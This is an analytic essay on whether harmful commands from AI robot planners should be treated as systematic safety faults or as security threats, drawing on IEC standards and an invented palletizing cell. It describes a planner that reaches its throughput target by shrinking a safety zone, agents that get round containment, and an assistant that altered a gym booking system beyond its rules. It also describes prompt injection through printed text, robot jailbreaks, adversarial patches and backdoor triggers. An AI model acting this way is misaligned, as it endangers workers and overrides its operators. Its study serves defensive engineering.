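# AI planner misbehavior: systematic safety fault or security threat

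## The planner, the safety controller beneath it, and two engineering traditions

A learned planner, or planner for short, is a trained model that turns a task and a stream of observations into a sequence of commands for a machine. It may be a large language model, which is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, or a related model that also takes in camera images. A planner can issue harmful commands because it learned a wrong rule in training, because someone tricked it, or because it reaches a target in a way its operators never wanted.

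Engineers who build industrial control systems had two disciplines for handling harmful behavior before AI planners arrived. Functional safety covers equipment that fails to perform its safety function, and it classifies bad designs as systematic failures, which are defects that somebody has to find and fix. Industrial cybersecurity covers people and programs that break a system's rules, and it involves assessing how capable and motivated they are. A harmful command from a planner could plausibly fall under either discipline, and the choice affects what a manufacturer has to prove and build.

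### A robot cell with a planner at the top

In a palletizing cell, for example, a robot arm lifts cartons off a conveyor and stacks them on a pallet, and workers sometimes walk in to clear a jam. The planner, at the top of the control equipment, reads the job order and the camera images and issues commands such as "pick the next carton" or "raise the arm speed". An ordinary motion controller turns those commands into motor movements. A separately developed, safety-rated controller sits beside it and receives signals from devices such as a laser scanner monitoring the floor. This safety controller can hold the arm below a speed limit or stop it, regardless of the planner's commands.

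The split between the planner and the motion controller is common in learned robotics. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe robots in which models select actions, controllers use those actions and feedback to compute commands, and motors and other actuators apply the commands to the body. A language model can select actions by choosing among skills the robot can already execute. The planner can run slowly while the controller rapidly corrects the arm's motion, as long as their outputs stay consistent. The split is less clear in policies that connect images and language to robot actions within one model, which Gao and colleagues also cover.

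For safety, the more important distinction is between the safety-related control system and the rest of the machine control system. *Safety of machinery* (2023), a technical specification from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), describes a machine control system as one that responds to signals from the machine, the process or an operator and generates outputs that make the machine operate as desired. The safety-related control system is the part that implements a safety function, which is a function whose failure can immediately increase the risk. Under these definitions, the planner and both controllers belong to one machine control system, but only the safety-rated controller carries out safety functions.

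### The vocabulary of functional safety

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety in electrical and programmable systems. The *SC40 Glossary* from STFC, a British public research body, describes functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on safety-related systems working correctly, together with other measures such as alarms, trips and interlocks. The standard starts from the equipment under control (EUC), which Johnson's *IEC 61508 (Definitions)* defines as the machinery, apparatus or plant that does the work. In the cell, the EUC is the arm and the conveyor.

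EUC risk is the risk arising from this equipment or from its interaction with its control system. Johnson adds that engineers should assess it independently of the countermeasures meant to reduce it. So they first estimate how dangerous the arm would be with only its ordinary controls, and then determine how much of that danger the safety functions have to remove. A planner's bad commands belong in the first estimate because they are one way ordinary control can make the arm dangerous. EEMUA's *Safety-Related System*, a definition from an association of industrial equipment users, defines the purpose of the safety functions as bringing the equipment to a safe state or keeping it there.

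A demand is a situation in which a safety function has to act. A worker stepping up to the pallet while the arm is moving fast, for example, places a demand on the speed limit. Between demands the function may do nothing visible, so a failure can stay hidden. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* gives the example of a shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds. A valve that takes longer has failed, but nobody may notice until it has to close in a test or a real emergency.

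IEC 61508 also separates failures by their effect. A dangerous failure prevents the safety function from working when it is needed, or makes it less likely to work. A safe failure triggers the function when nothing is wrong, such as when a scanner stops the arm because of a patch of dust. Safe failures interrupt production but don't harm the workers.

How reliable a safety function has to be depends on its safety integrity level (SIL). There are four levels, with SIL 4 the most demanding, and higher levels also require more rigorous development. The ILO Encyclopaedia, describing the draft that became IEC 61508, ties each level to a target failure measure. For a protection system that acts on demand, the measure is the probability that it fails when called upon. As an invented example, if that probability were one in a thousand and each cell had one demand a year, the system would miss a demand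 about once in a thousand years in a single cell, or about once a year across a thousand cells. For functions that act very often or continuously, the measure is an hourly failure rate. Machine builders may also use the performance levels in ISO 13849-1, which the IEC lists alongside the SIL.

The standard's most important distinction for planners is between causes of failure. A random hardware failure results from physical degradation and occurs at an unpredictable time. Parts of the same type degrade in similar ways, so engineers can estimate a failure rate. Lundteigen and Rausand describe that rate as constant during a component's useful life but changing during early use and wear-out.

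The entry *systematic failure* (2014) in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, uses text from the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 to define a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Replacing the broken part with an identical one does not fix it. According to the entry, it "can only be eliminated by a modification of the design", or of how people manufacture, operate or document the equipment, or of "other relevant factors". IEC 61508 classes software faults as systematic because code does not wear out. Other examples from Lundteigen and Rausand are a valve fitted the wrong way round and a cover left on a gas detector after commissioning.

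"Deterministic" here means that the same condition triggers the failure every time it occurs, until someone corrects the underlying mistake. It does not mean that the equipment fails all the time. Lundteigen and Rausand adapt a diagram from the technical report ISO/TR 12489 in which a failure requires both a mistake and a condition that triggers it. Someone makes the mistake at some point in the equipment's life, and it remains in place, often undiscovered. It causes no failure until the triggering condition occurs, which happens with some probability *p*.

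So testing a system under one set of conditions does not show that it is free of systematic faults under another. Lundteigen and Rausand also allow that if the triggering condition occurs at random, one can argue that the failure is random too, even though the condition always leads to the failure.

Duplicating equipment does not protect against this class of failure, because two controllers with the same programming error will fail together when the triggering condition occurs. Published failure rates also tend to omit such failures. Lundteigen and Rausand report that manufacturers' figures mainly cover random hardware failures, while users experience both kinds and often see higher rates.

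The safety view depends on whether a command from a trained model fits the definition. The wording may change, since IEC (2025) circulated a draft third edition of the standard's vocabulary for a vote that closed on 9 May 2025.

### The vocabulary of industrial security

The IEC 62443 series does for the security of industrial control systems roughly what IEC 61508 does for their safety. Its vocabulary is less settled on whether a security problem requires intent to harm, a question that matters a great deal for planners.

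IEC (2009), the terminology part of the series, defines an attack narrowly, as an assault that comes from an intelligent threat and deliberately tries to evade a system's defenses and violate its security policy. An insider can also carry out an attack, by using authorized access in ways that those who granted it did not approve. But the document defines security more broadly, to include preventing "intentional or unintentional interference" with proper operation. The American standard from which it derives is also broad. IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, reproduces its definition of a security violation, which covers the actions of "a well-meaning insider" as well as intrusions.

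IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020) defines a threat as a circumstance or event that could adversely affect an organization's operations or assets. A note adds people who break security policy, intentionally or not, for example by modifying control logic or protection parameters. This part of the series also uses "threat source", which can be an intent to exploit a weakness or a situation that exploits one by accident. The 2023 machinery specification is much narrower and focuses on intentional malicious actions.

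A threat agent is a person or thing that carries out, or could carry out, an attack or other security violation. ISAGCA, a cybersecurity alliance within the International Society of Automation, describes threat agents by their skills, resources and motivation. It treats non-malicious human error separately, as another way someone can unknowingly exploit a weakness.

That weakness is a vulnerability, meaning a flaw in a system's design, implementation, operation or management that someone could exploit. The same design flaw can be a vulnerability to a security engineer and a systematic fault to a safety engineer.

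Engineers organize defenses by dividing a system into zones, grouping assets by risk or by other criteria such as function, location or required access. A conduit is a group of communication channels that connect zones and share security requirements. In the palletizing cell, the planner's computer and its cameras might form one zone and the motion controller another. The safety-rated controller would get its own zone, because one requirement in the 2020 standard is headed "Separate safety related assets".

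A zone can have communication paths other than cables. The IEC's 2009 definitions include portable media, human interactions and the state of the physical plant. A camera that can read the print on a carton therefore creates a path from the carton to the planner.

A countermeasure is anything engineers install or do to make an attack less likely or less harmful, such as adding a firewall or changing a default password. It may prevent the problem, limit the harm or report what happened so that somebody can correct it. The 2020 standard avoids "control", the term used in other fields, because "process control" already means something else in a factory.

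The security level (SL) determines how strong the countermeasures have to be. IEC defined it in 2020 as a measure of confidence that a system, zone or conduit is free from vulnerabilities and "functions in the intended manner". The risk assessment sets a target level for each zone and conduit, and engineers compare that target with the levels the equipment can reach. The definition does not mention the violator, who appears only in the descriptions of the four levels. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard*, an equipment maker's summary, describes these levels as follows.

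| Level | Intent | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | None; casual or coincidental violation | Non-intentional | One individual | No attack skills | None; mistakes |
| SL 2 | Deliberate | Simple | Low; an isolated individual | Generic | Low |
| SL 3 | Deliberate | Sophisticated attack | Moderate; a hacker group | Specific to industrial control systems | Moderate |
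| SL 4 | Deliberate | Sophisticated campaign | Extended; multi-disciplinary teams | Specific to industrial control systems | High |

The SL 1 row calls for some caution because the grade concerns casual or coincidental violation, and Schneider Electric supplied the entries for skills and motivation. The kinds of actor assigned to each grade are even less fixed. Schneider Electric places cybercrime at SL 2, while OT Security Notes (2026), a set of lecture notes, places organized crime at SL 3 and gives script kiddies and disgruntled employees as examples for SL 2.

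This scheme already treats software as a user. *Meaning of the security level*, from the industrial drive maker SEW-Eurodrive, reproduces the SL 1 wording from the part of the series on components. It calls for equipment to identify and authenticate all users, including software processes and devices as well as people. A planner is a software process, so the motion controller would have to check that a command really came from the planner. That check would not stop a harmful command from the genuine planner, and it is harder to say whether the levels can describe the planner itself as a violator.

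### How a planner comes to give a harmful command

A model misgeneralizes when it acts competently in new conditions but follows a rule or goal it learned by accident in training. A planner that misgeneralizes may still choose sensible grips and build neat stacks, so its mistake shows only where the accidental rule and the intended one lead to different actions. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that systems that learn only from recorded data may behave unpredictably when the real environment differs even slightly from what the data covered. Misgeneralization is a narrower problem, because anyone who knew the accidental rule could predict what the planner would do.

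A jailbreak is input that a person crafts to make a model do what its restrictions forbid. For example, an operator at the cell's terminal might tell the planner that a test is under way and that its speed rules are suspended. The person interacts with the model directly and may well be authorized to use the terminal.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them as if its operator had given them. This is possible because a language model receives data and instructions through the same input, and Qi and colleagues describe the boundary between the two as blurred. Their example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Until Microsoft patched it, a specially crafted email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. The same kind of attack on a chatbot may produce only misleading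 text, but Qi and colleagues point out that it can trigger irreversible real-world actions when the system is able to act.

Goal pursuit occurs when the planner, without being instructed to, reaches an objective by acting in ways that cross limits it was meant to keep. This can happen without an outsider's involvement, and the objective may be exactly the one its operators set. Qi and colleagues describe a related problem, reward hacking, in which a model that learns by trial and error from a numerical reward can come to exploit a badly specified objective in unsafe ways. Goal pursuit can be hard to distinguish from misgeneralization, since a planner may cross a limit because nothing in its training taught it that the limit applied.

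### One command with three histories

This case and its figures are invented. On a night shift, the planner in a palletizing cell sends the motion controller a command to raise the arm's speed from 0.25 to 1.5 metres per second. A worker is kneeling beside the pallet to free a torn carton. The command could have had any of three causes.

In history A, the planner learned that an amber lamp means an empty cell, because every recording it trained on came from plants where this was true. In this plant, the amber lamp also lights during a jam, when workers walk in. The planner detects the lamp and raises the speed.

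In history B, someone has printed a line of text on a carton for a planner to read. It says that the area is clear and that handling equipment should run at full speed. The camera picks up the text, and the planner follows it as if it were part of the job order.

In History C, the planner has a throughput target. In the planner's records, slowdowns and stops reduce the number of cartons per hour, and the planner has found that changing a zone setting makes them less frequent. The zone is an area of floor, not a security zone as defined in IEC 62443. When the scanner detects a person inside it, the safety-rated controller limits the arm's speed. The company that installed the cell left the setting open to changes from the planner's network. Nobody told the planner to change the setting, but it shrinks the zone and then sends the speed command.

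The motion controller logs the same speed command in each history, but the safety-rated controller's role differs. In histories A and B, the worker is inside the zone, so the command creates a demand on the speed limit. If the limit works, the arm stays slow and the worker may never learn that anything happened. In history C, the worker is kneeling outside the shrunken zone, so no demand arises and the arm speeds up while the safety-rated controller operates exactly as configured.

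## The case for treating it as a systematic fault

No part wore out or broke in any of the three night-shift histories. A safety engineer would trace the speed command to the training recordings, to a model that follows printed text, or to the open zone setting. People made the choices behind these causes, sometimes without noticing, and can change them. These facts make up most of the case for calling planner misbehavior a systematic fault.

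### The argument, premise by premise

Software does not wear out. Kenexis' *Systematic safety integrity what you need to know*, a consultancy's guide, calls the software bug the classic systematic failure because it repeats in every copy of a program under identical circumstances. Copying a planner also copies its weights, the numbers that training adjusts inside the model, so if a manufacturer ships the palletizing planner to a hundred plants, all hundred cells have the amber-lamp mistake.

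The computer that runs a planner can still have random hardware failures, such as a flipped bit in memory that could turn a safe command into a dangerous one. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, the international technical report on using AI in and around safety functions. It cites research that found deep neural networks have low vulnerability to such errors. TR 5469 keeps the division between random hardware faults and systematic faults without adding a third kind, and it extends the catalogue of measures against systematic failures to suit AI.

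The next premise is that a planner's behavior follows from things people designed or chose. A language-model planner computes a probability for each possible next token (a fragment of a word or an action code), picks one with a sampling routine, and repeats this until the command is complete. The developer chose the training data and the procedure that produced the weights. The integrator (the company that installed the cell) wrote the prompt, and somebody set how often the sampling routine picks a less likely token.

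In functional safety, a bad reaction to an input has long counted as a design fault. The ILO Encyclopaedia includes among systematic faults the design errors that make a system fail on "some particular combination of inputs", or on incorrect inputs from sensors. History B is the obvious difficulty, because a stranger wrote the text on the carton. On this view, that text is only the triggering condition, and the fault is that the planner obeys text on cartons at all.

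History C can also be treated as a systematic fault, although it looks less like a bug because the planner was reaching its target. TR 5469 lists reward hacking among the risk factors of AI systems and treats it as an engineering problem. In its example, a camera system rewarded for detecting people follows them with its sensors and may miss critical events elsewhere. One remedy it gives is an independent system that checks the reward claims. In the palletizing cell, the corresponding flaw is a throughput target that penalizes every slowdown, including those that protect workers.

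The last premise is that the people who control the planner's design are responsible for its behavior. The developer can retrain the planner and the integrator can lock the zone setting, but the worker beside the pallet can do neither. However, "the maker" is often more than one company. In TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026), Bernard Montel of the security vendor Tenable holds the developer responsible for baseline safety and the model's guardrails, and the business that deploys it responsible for permissions and system access. By that rule, the developer is mainly responsible for history A, and whoever left the setting open is at least partly responsible for history C.

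### Who objects to the word "rogue"

The responsibility premise became a public argument in 2026, after agents from several AI companies broke into outside computer systems during tests. An agent here is a model that takes a series of actions by itself to carry out a task, as a planner does. News reports and some companies called these agents rogue.

Montel objects that the label "rogue" gives vendors a scapegoat and draws attention away from controls such as strict permissions and isolated networks. He regards the models as mathematical optimizers without malice or free will. In his view, they almost always do what their developers optimized them to do, but in a way nobody anticipated. The journalist Higgins says in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (2026) that the word lets companies like OpenAI avoid responsibility. A technology law and ethics scholar similarly argues in Homeland Security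 Newswire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* (2026) that people who don't specify limits on what software may do should not be surprised when it tries every option.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has taken the same position. According to CNA's *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*, he said on 25 September 2026 that he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and that reviews of audit trails had shown the systems carrying out instructions. California has made part of this position law. According to Common Dreams' opinion piece *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*, the state's AB 316 stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, although they can still contest causation and foreseeability.

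The evidence for this argument is mixed. Higgins writes that OpenAI's agents did not appear to be restricted from hacking the outside servers that held government databases. But Common Dreams reports that OpenAI acknowledged a separate incident in July, in which its models did face controls meant to isolate them from the internet but got around them. A defender of the argument can reply that a weak barrier is also a design fault, which seems right.

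Responsibility is also limited when a third party causes the harm. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, recalls that Ferguson dissented two years earlier when the FTC penalized the maker of a writing tool that could generate fake reviews. He warned against punishing a developer for making a general-purpose tool that others could misuse. A jailbreak is closer to that case than to an agent acting on its own.

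Even where the blame argument succeeds, it doesn't establish that the fault is a systematic failure in the IEC 61508 sense. A company can be just as responsible for a security hole, and Montel's own remedies are mostly security measures. The argument rules out "the machine did it" as an excuse but doesn't settle which engineering discipline should handle the problem.

### Experiments on learned goals

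Stronger support comes from experiments in which researchers produced goal-like misbehavior, found a cause in the training setup and in one case removed it. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still played skillfully but ran to the end of the level, because it had learned the wrong target.

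*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how this can happen even when the reward is correct. Training selects weights that score well on the training data, but two sets of weights that both score well may still behave differently in new conditions. Which set training produces depends on the model's built-in tendencies and on random effects, such as the initial values of the weights.

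Under one definition, a case counts as goal misgeneralization if the model could still do the intended task in the new setting but its behavior fits some other goal. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to have a "desire" to pursue it. This helps the safety view, because engineers can describe a planner as following the wrong goal without attributing intentions to it.

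In their main example, an agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and during training a second bot showed it the correct order. The researchers then replaced that bot with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it and collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. This lowered its reward less, since an agent that does nothing or acts at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1.

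In another experiment, longer training episodes fixed the problem. Agents in a grid-based game collected apples for reward and could pick up shields against monsters. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had met situations without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

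Shah and colleagues also produced the effect without further training. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten worked arithmetic problems, each with two unknown values that the model had to request. When a new problem had no unknowns, Gopher still output a question such as "What's 6?" before answering. It had learned the wrong rule from the prompt, and an integrator can write such a prompt without changing the model's weights.

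These systems are old, and most ran in simple games, but a later result on robot models points the same way. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues published *LIBERO-PRO*, a set of altered simulation tasks for vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into robot movements. Models that scored above 90% on the standard tasks fell to zero under the altered conditions. Some still carried out the grasp after the researchers replaced the target object with an irrelevant one. Part of that drop may be loss of skill, which Shah and colleagues would not count as goal misgeneralization, but repeating a practiced grasp on the wrong object is close to running past the coin.

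All of this fits history A very well. It fits history C only if the planner's interference with the zone setting is also an accident of training, and none of these experiments involved a model that changed its own safety limits.

### How TR 5469 handles a learned component

TR 5469 offers guidance and leaves formal requirements to the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series. It sorts AI by how close the AI is to a safety function. The palletizing examples in this table are invented.

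| Usage level | Where the AI is | Palletizing example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety-related system, able to make automated decisions | A learned person detector that triggers the stop |
| A2 | Inside the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A model that diagnoses faults in the scanner |
| B1, B2 | Used only while developing the safety-related system | A tool that helps engineers write the safety controller's program |
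| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A planner whose commands create demands on the speed limit |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A planner behind strict separation and limits on its behavior |

TR 5469 gives a system that raises or lowers the rate of demands as its example of level C. A planner can therefore be entirely outside the safety controller and still need attention from safety engineers.

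The other half of the scheme sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. Class II covers AI that those standards only partly address, so engineers have to find additional methods. Class III covers AI for which no known methods reduce risk enough. TR 5469 expects deep learning models to fall into Class II or III, although the ordinary software libraries underneath them can be Class I.

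Under TR 5469, engineers can assemble a suitable set of requirements for a level C planner if it belongs to Class II and does not keep learning in operation. TR 5469 provides no such set for a Class III planner at that level. At level D, existing safety concepts suffice for every class, and the model may even keep learning. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to isolate the planner and put less effort into understanding it.

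For Class II, much of the work is tying the data to the hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could hurt someone. They check that every listed scenario has data and that the test data cover its reasonable variations. They also check that there are enough data and that the results stay stable when inputs vary in expected ways. These checks would have exposed the gap in the palletizing cell's recordings if its hazard analysis had included a worker clearing a jam under an amber lamp, but they can't reveal a scenario that nobody listed.

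An annex to TR 5469 covers which of the software techniques in IEC 61508-3 carry over to AI. Many do, including error-detecting codes and diverse monitors. Tracing requirements through to the software is harder. TR 5469 gives the example of detecting every pedestrian on a road. This safety goal is easy to state, but the possible cases, such as a person in a wheelchair, are hard to define completely.

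This approach only partly covers attacks. TR 5469 discusses inputs crafted to make a model compute the wrong output, but it covers only how to keep the system safe when such a threat is present, not how to control the malicious action itself. So for history B, it would help engineers contain the speed command but not deal with the person who printed the carton.

### Harm when nothing malfunctions

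The planner in history A did what its training had prepared it to do, so someone could object that nothing failed. Car engineers faced the same problem with driver assistance, because a working camera may still not recognize a pedestrian in low sun. ISO 21448 (2022), a road-vehicle standard, covers such cases with the term "functional insufficiency", which means either a specification that is incomplete for the situation or a limit on what the technology can do. The insufficiency leads to dangerous behavior when a triggering condition occurs.

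Lundteigen and Rausand describe systematic failures in nearly the same way, as a mistake plus a triggering condition. In history A, the planner cannot distinguish a jammed cell from an empty one by the cell's lamp, and the jam is the triggering condition. In history C, the specification is insufficient because it required more cartons per hour but did not prohibit the planner from changing the safety settings.

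ISO 21448 doesn't apply to palletizing cells, so a machine builder can only borrow the idea. Its existence may also weaken the case. The car industry already had a functional safety standard, ISO 26262, for harm from malfunctions, and it wrote a second one for insufficiencies, which suggests that its engineers found the older concept too narrow. Defenders can answer that under both standards, engineers look for a cause in the design and change it, which is what defenders want for planners too.

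### "Related in a deterministic way to a certain cause"

The IEC 61508 definition itself is harder to meet, because it requires a failure to be related to its cause in a deterministic way. A planner that samples its output may raise the speed at one amber lamp and leave it unchanged at the next, which does not seem deterministic.

Defenders note that the sampling routine uses a pseudo-random number generator, so the same weights, inputs, settings and starting number produce the same command, apart from small differences in how parallel hardware rounds its arithmetic. Engineers can also make the planner always choose the most probable token. TR 5469 likewise describes AI models as often deterministic, with outputs that only seem probabilistic.

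This answer is correct but leaves most of the question open, because the same camera image never recurs in a working plant. Suppose the planner gives the speed command in 2% of jams when the amber lamp is lit. The weights account for the 2%, but an engineer can't tell from them which jam will be the dangerous one.

A better defense is that many accepted systematic failures also occur at random. Stephen Thomas, a member of the IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 committees, gives examples in *IEC 61511 is Wrong About Systematic Failures*. An undersized actuator will never close its valve under pressure, so that failure is deterministic. Inadequate freeze protection is also a design error, but it causes failures at random times. Thomas notes that a strict reading of IEC 61508 would exclude such random failures, although engineers routinely call them systematic. If they count as systematic, randomness is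 hardly a reason to exclude a sampled planner's failures. Whether anyone can calculate the planner's failure rate is a separate dispute.

The phrase "a certain cause" raises another doubt, because no engineer can point to a faulty line of code. TR 5469 notes that training data take the place of a formal specification, so engineers cannot trace a given behavior to individual statements. The defenders reply that the cause only has to exist and may still be undiscovered, as a conventional software bug may be for years. This is fair, but engineers who have never found the cause can only guess whether a change removed it.

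### "Consistently occurs under particular conditions"

IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industries, drops "deterministic" from the definition and describes a failure related to a pre-existing fault, which "consistently occurs under particular conditions". Thomas considers this wording much vaguer and thinks it covers many failures that are partly random. Part 192 of the IEC's own vocabulary has a third definition, which Ladkin (2018) points out is inconsistent with IEC 61508 in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a system safety mailing list.

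Whether a planner's failure counts as consistent depends on how narrowly the conditions are defined. If they include the exact image and the random seed, the failure occurs every time, but no test team could list all such conditions. A team can test a broader condition such as "amber lamp during a jam", but a failure that occurs 2% of the time is not consistent in the ordinary sense. Defenders of the systematic-fault view can say that the planner's tendency is consistent even though its individual commands vary. That stretches the definition, though probably no further than counting inadequate freeze protection as a systematic fault already does.

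The term "pre-existing" fits histories A and B, where the weights contained the mistake before the shift began. It fits history C less clearly, since the planner found the useful setting in its own records while working. Shah and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent that never stopped learning earned reward by chopping down trees. As it got better, it usually cleared the whole forest, which then took a long time to recover. A defender of the systematic-fault view would say the earlier fault was the decision to let the system learn, or to let it reach the setting, without a limit.

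### "Can only be eliminated by a modification"

The standard way to correct a trained planner is to train it further on better data, but this may disturb its other behavior. TR 5469 warns that training data added to reduce one risk can affect the measures against other risks, and that engineers cannot test each influence separately. Training on recordings of amber lamps during jams might correct the mistake in history A, but it might also make the planner slow down for every orange reflection or weaken its reaction to a different lamp.

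Defenders of this classification can point out that the definition requires only that nothing short of a modification will remove the fault, not that every modification will. A planner meets that condition because reloading the same weights brings the fault back. The definition also permits changes other than retraining, since "other relevant factors" could include locking the zone setting or taking speed commands away from the planner. In the game with monsters and shields, more varied training did remove the problem.

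This reading of the text is convincing, but the standards committee drew a problematic conclusion from it. The safety consultancy exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures* recounts that the committee left systematic failures out of the failure-rate analysis because it assumed a fix would always be completely effective. exida says that fixes may not be completely effective in practice, and that all failures should count. This correction applies especially clearly to a retrained planner. Its fault can qualify as systematic, but that does not justify assuming the next update will remove it.

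### "Failure" without a full specification

Calling a command a failure requires knowing what the planner should have done instead. Nobody writes a complete specification for a language model, and TR 5469 acknowledges that vague specifications make safety harder to assure. It describes "a new type of uncertainty beyond the scope of current functional safety assessments" when AI works in complex, incompletely defined environments.

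On the safety view, engineers can avoid this problem in practice by specifying the machine's behaviour instead of the planner's inner workings. The rule "The arm stays below 0.25 metres per second while a person is near the pallet" is short and testable, and a command that would break it is wrong whatever produced it. By this standard, the planner misbehaved in all three histories.

If engineers write that rule to apply "while the scanner detects a person inside the zone", the arm in History C did not break it, because the planner had already shrunk the zone. The rule has to refer to the actual worker, or engineers have to forbid the planner to change the zone. If they did neither, a defender of the systematic-fault view can still call the omission an insufficiency of specification and count it as a design fault.

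That reply can be given after every accident, which is both a strength and a weakness. Thomas describes a device rated for 150 degrees Fahrenheit that fails at 145, a failure that engineers could call random or blame on a specification with too little margin. He concludes that they should treat every failure as potentially systematic until they know they can't feasibly prevent it. For planners, this is sensible advice after an accident, because it prompts someone to look for a cause they can change. It helps much less beforehand, when the manufacturer has to show that the weights contain no other fault like the one with the amber lamp.

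## The case for treating it as a security threat

In history B, someone chose the words on the carton because they expected a planner to follow them. The safety view treats those words as a triggering condition, like the amber lamp in history A, but nobody arranges for the lamp to light while a worker is kneeling beside the pallet. If the developer retrains the planner to ignore the sentence on the carton, whoever chose it can print another. Security engineers are used to opponents who adapt to each fix, which is a good reason to give them the problem.

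### An attacker's purpose behind genuine credentials

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in four other countries, gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to a company's financial systems. An attacker who compromises a minor tool that the agent uses can then send carefully worded requests to change contracts and approve payments through the agent. Because the agent acts under its own trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate and staff are slow to notice.

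History B works the same way. The person who printed the carton has no account on the cell's network and doesn't need one. The motion controller checks that the speed command came from the planner, and it did. The Robot Report's *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026), an article sponsored by VicOne, describes how robots in general may act on manipulated input while the camera, model and controller all still work. VicOne sells security tools for this problem, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

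Think Digital Partners' *When AI goes off script* (2025) goes further and claims that a manipulated AI may act with "deliberate, dangerous intent". The security case doesn't depend on this claim, because in history B the intent comes from the person with the printer, who uses the planner's access.

An attacker can also interfere before the planner reaches the plant. The Robot Report describes GoBA, a 2025 study in which an ordinary object, such as a coffee mug, could trigger behavior that an attacker had hidden in a robot model. The attack succeeded 97% of the time, and the model performed normally on inputs without the trigger. This is a serious problem for the data checks in TR 5469, because engineers who test a planner on representative scenes have no reason to include a trigger that an attacker has deliberately hidden from them.

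### How often attacks on robots succeed

In 2024, Robey and colleagues published RoboPAIR, an automated jailbreak for robots controlled by language models. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), it succeeded in 100% of cases on each of three systems: the self-driving model NVIDIA Dolphins, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal with GPT-4o as its planner, and a Unitree Go2 robot dog that used GPT-3.5. Those language models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current planners.

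*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports a visual attack on OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, in the LIBERO set of robot tasks. When the attacker had full access to the model, the attack succeeded every time. Without that access, it succeeded in 86.0% of cases with simulated patches in the camera's view and 79.3% with physical ones.

The same measure was 23.5% with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless one, so the model would probably have failed some of those tasks anyway. On a real Franka arm, a printed patch made the robot move to a position the attacker chose and stay there until someone removed the patch. In the palletizing cell, a motionless arm would usually be safe. The experiment shows that an outsider can control the arm, but not that they can injure someone with it.

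Shawshank, a benchmark covered in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, is closer to history B because the harmful cues are in the robot's surroundings rather than in an explicit command. Its attacks succeeded at 2.5 times the rate of BadRobot, an earlier attack that used spoken requests.

Attacks can also transfer between models. *JailWAM* (2026) covers four world action models, which choose movements and predict how a scene will change, and two vision-language-action models, all in the RoboTwin simulator. Instructions written to attack one model produced unsafe movements on models with a different internal design. In a test on unfamiliar architectures and environments, the motion failure rate was 46.5%. An attacker may therefore not need a copy of the cell's planner.

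*AGENTSAFE* (2025), a benchmark of hazardous instructions, reports less alarming results. Even under jailbreak attacks, the GPT model tested refused to plan 84.94% of the tasks that involved harming a person and carried out only 0.59%. Grok and Gemini carried out more, but still a relatively small share.

Part of the reason is that the agents struggled to complete the harmful tasks, and this protection will weaken as planners improve. A low completion rate on long household tasks would also do little to protect a worker in the palletizing cell, because the planner could harm them with a single speed command of a kind it sends all day.

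### A planner that tries other routes

A capable planner might try another route when an interlock blocks the first, unlike a relay that sticks because its contacts are worn. If changing one setting doesn't reduce slowdowns, the planner can change another and compare the cartons per hour. ASD warns that agents based on language models may even bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives.

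According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) raised a similar concern in August 2026, warning that agents can discover weaknesses in the controls around them and may escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them. The evidence is still limited. The UK's AI Security Institute saw agents take worrying actions without specific prompting in its own cyber tests, but it stressed that it had deliberately allowed internet access and that no model had escaped its sandbox.

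ASD (2026) commented on a more ordinary case, which involved no attacker and no test. According to a news report, an AI assistant whose user only wanted a place in a class altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. History C has the same pattern, with a floor zone in place of the waiting list and much more at stake.

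A planner can combine steps that are harmless separately, and this makes it more like an adversary than searching for a way through does, since water also finds the weakest joint in a pipe. Shrinking the zone hurts nobody while the arm is slow, and raising the speed is routine in an empty cell. Engineers who test each command separately could approve both and still miss the danger in history C.

### Worst cases and innocent violations

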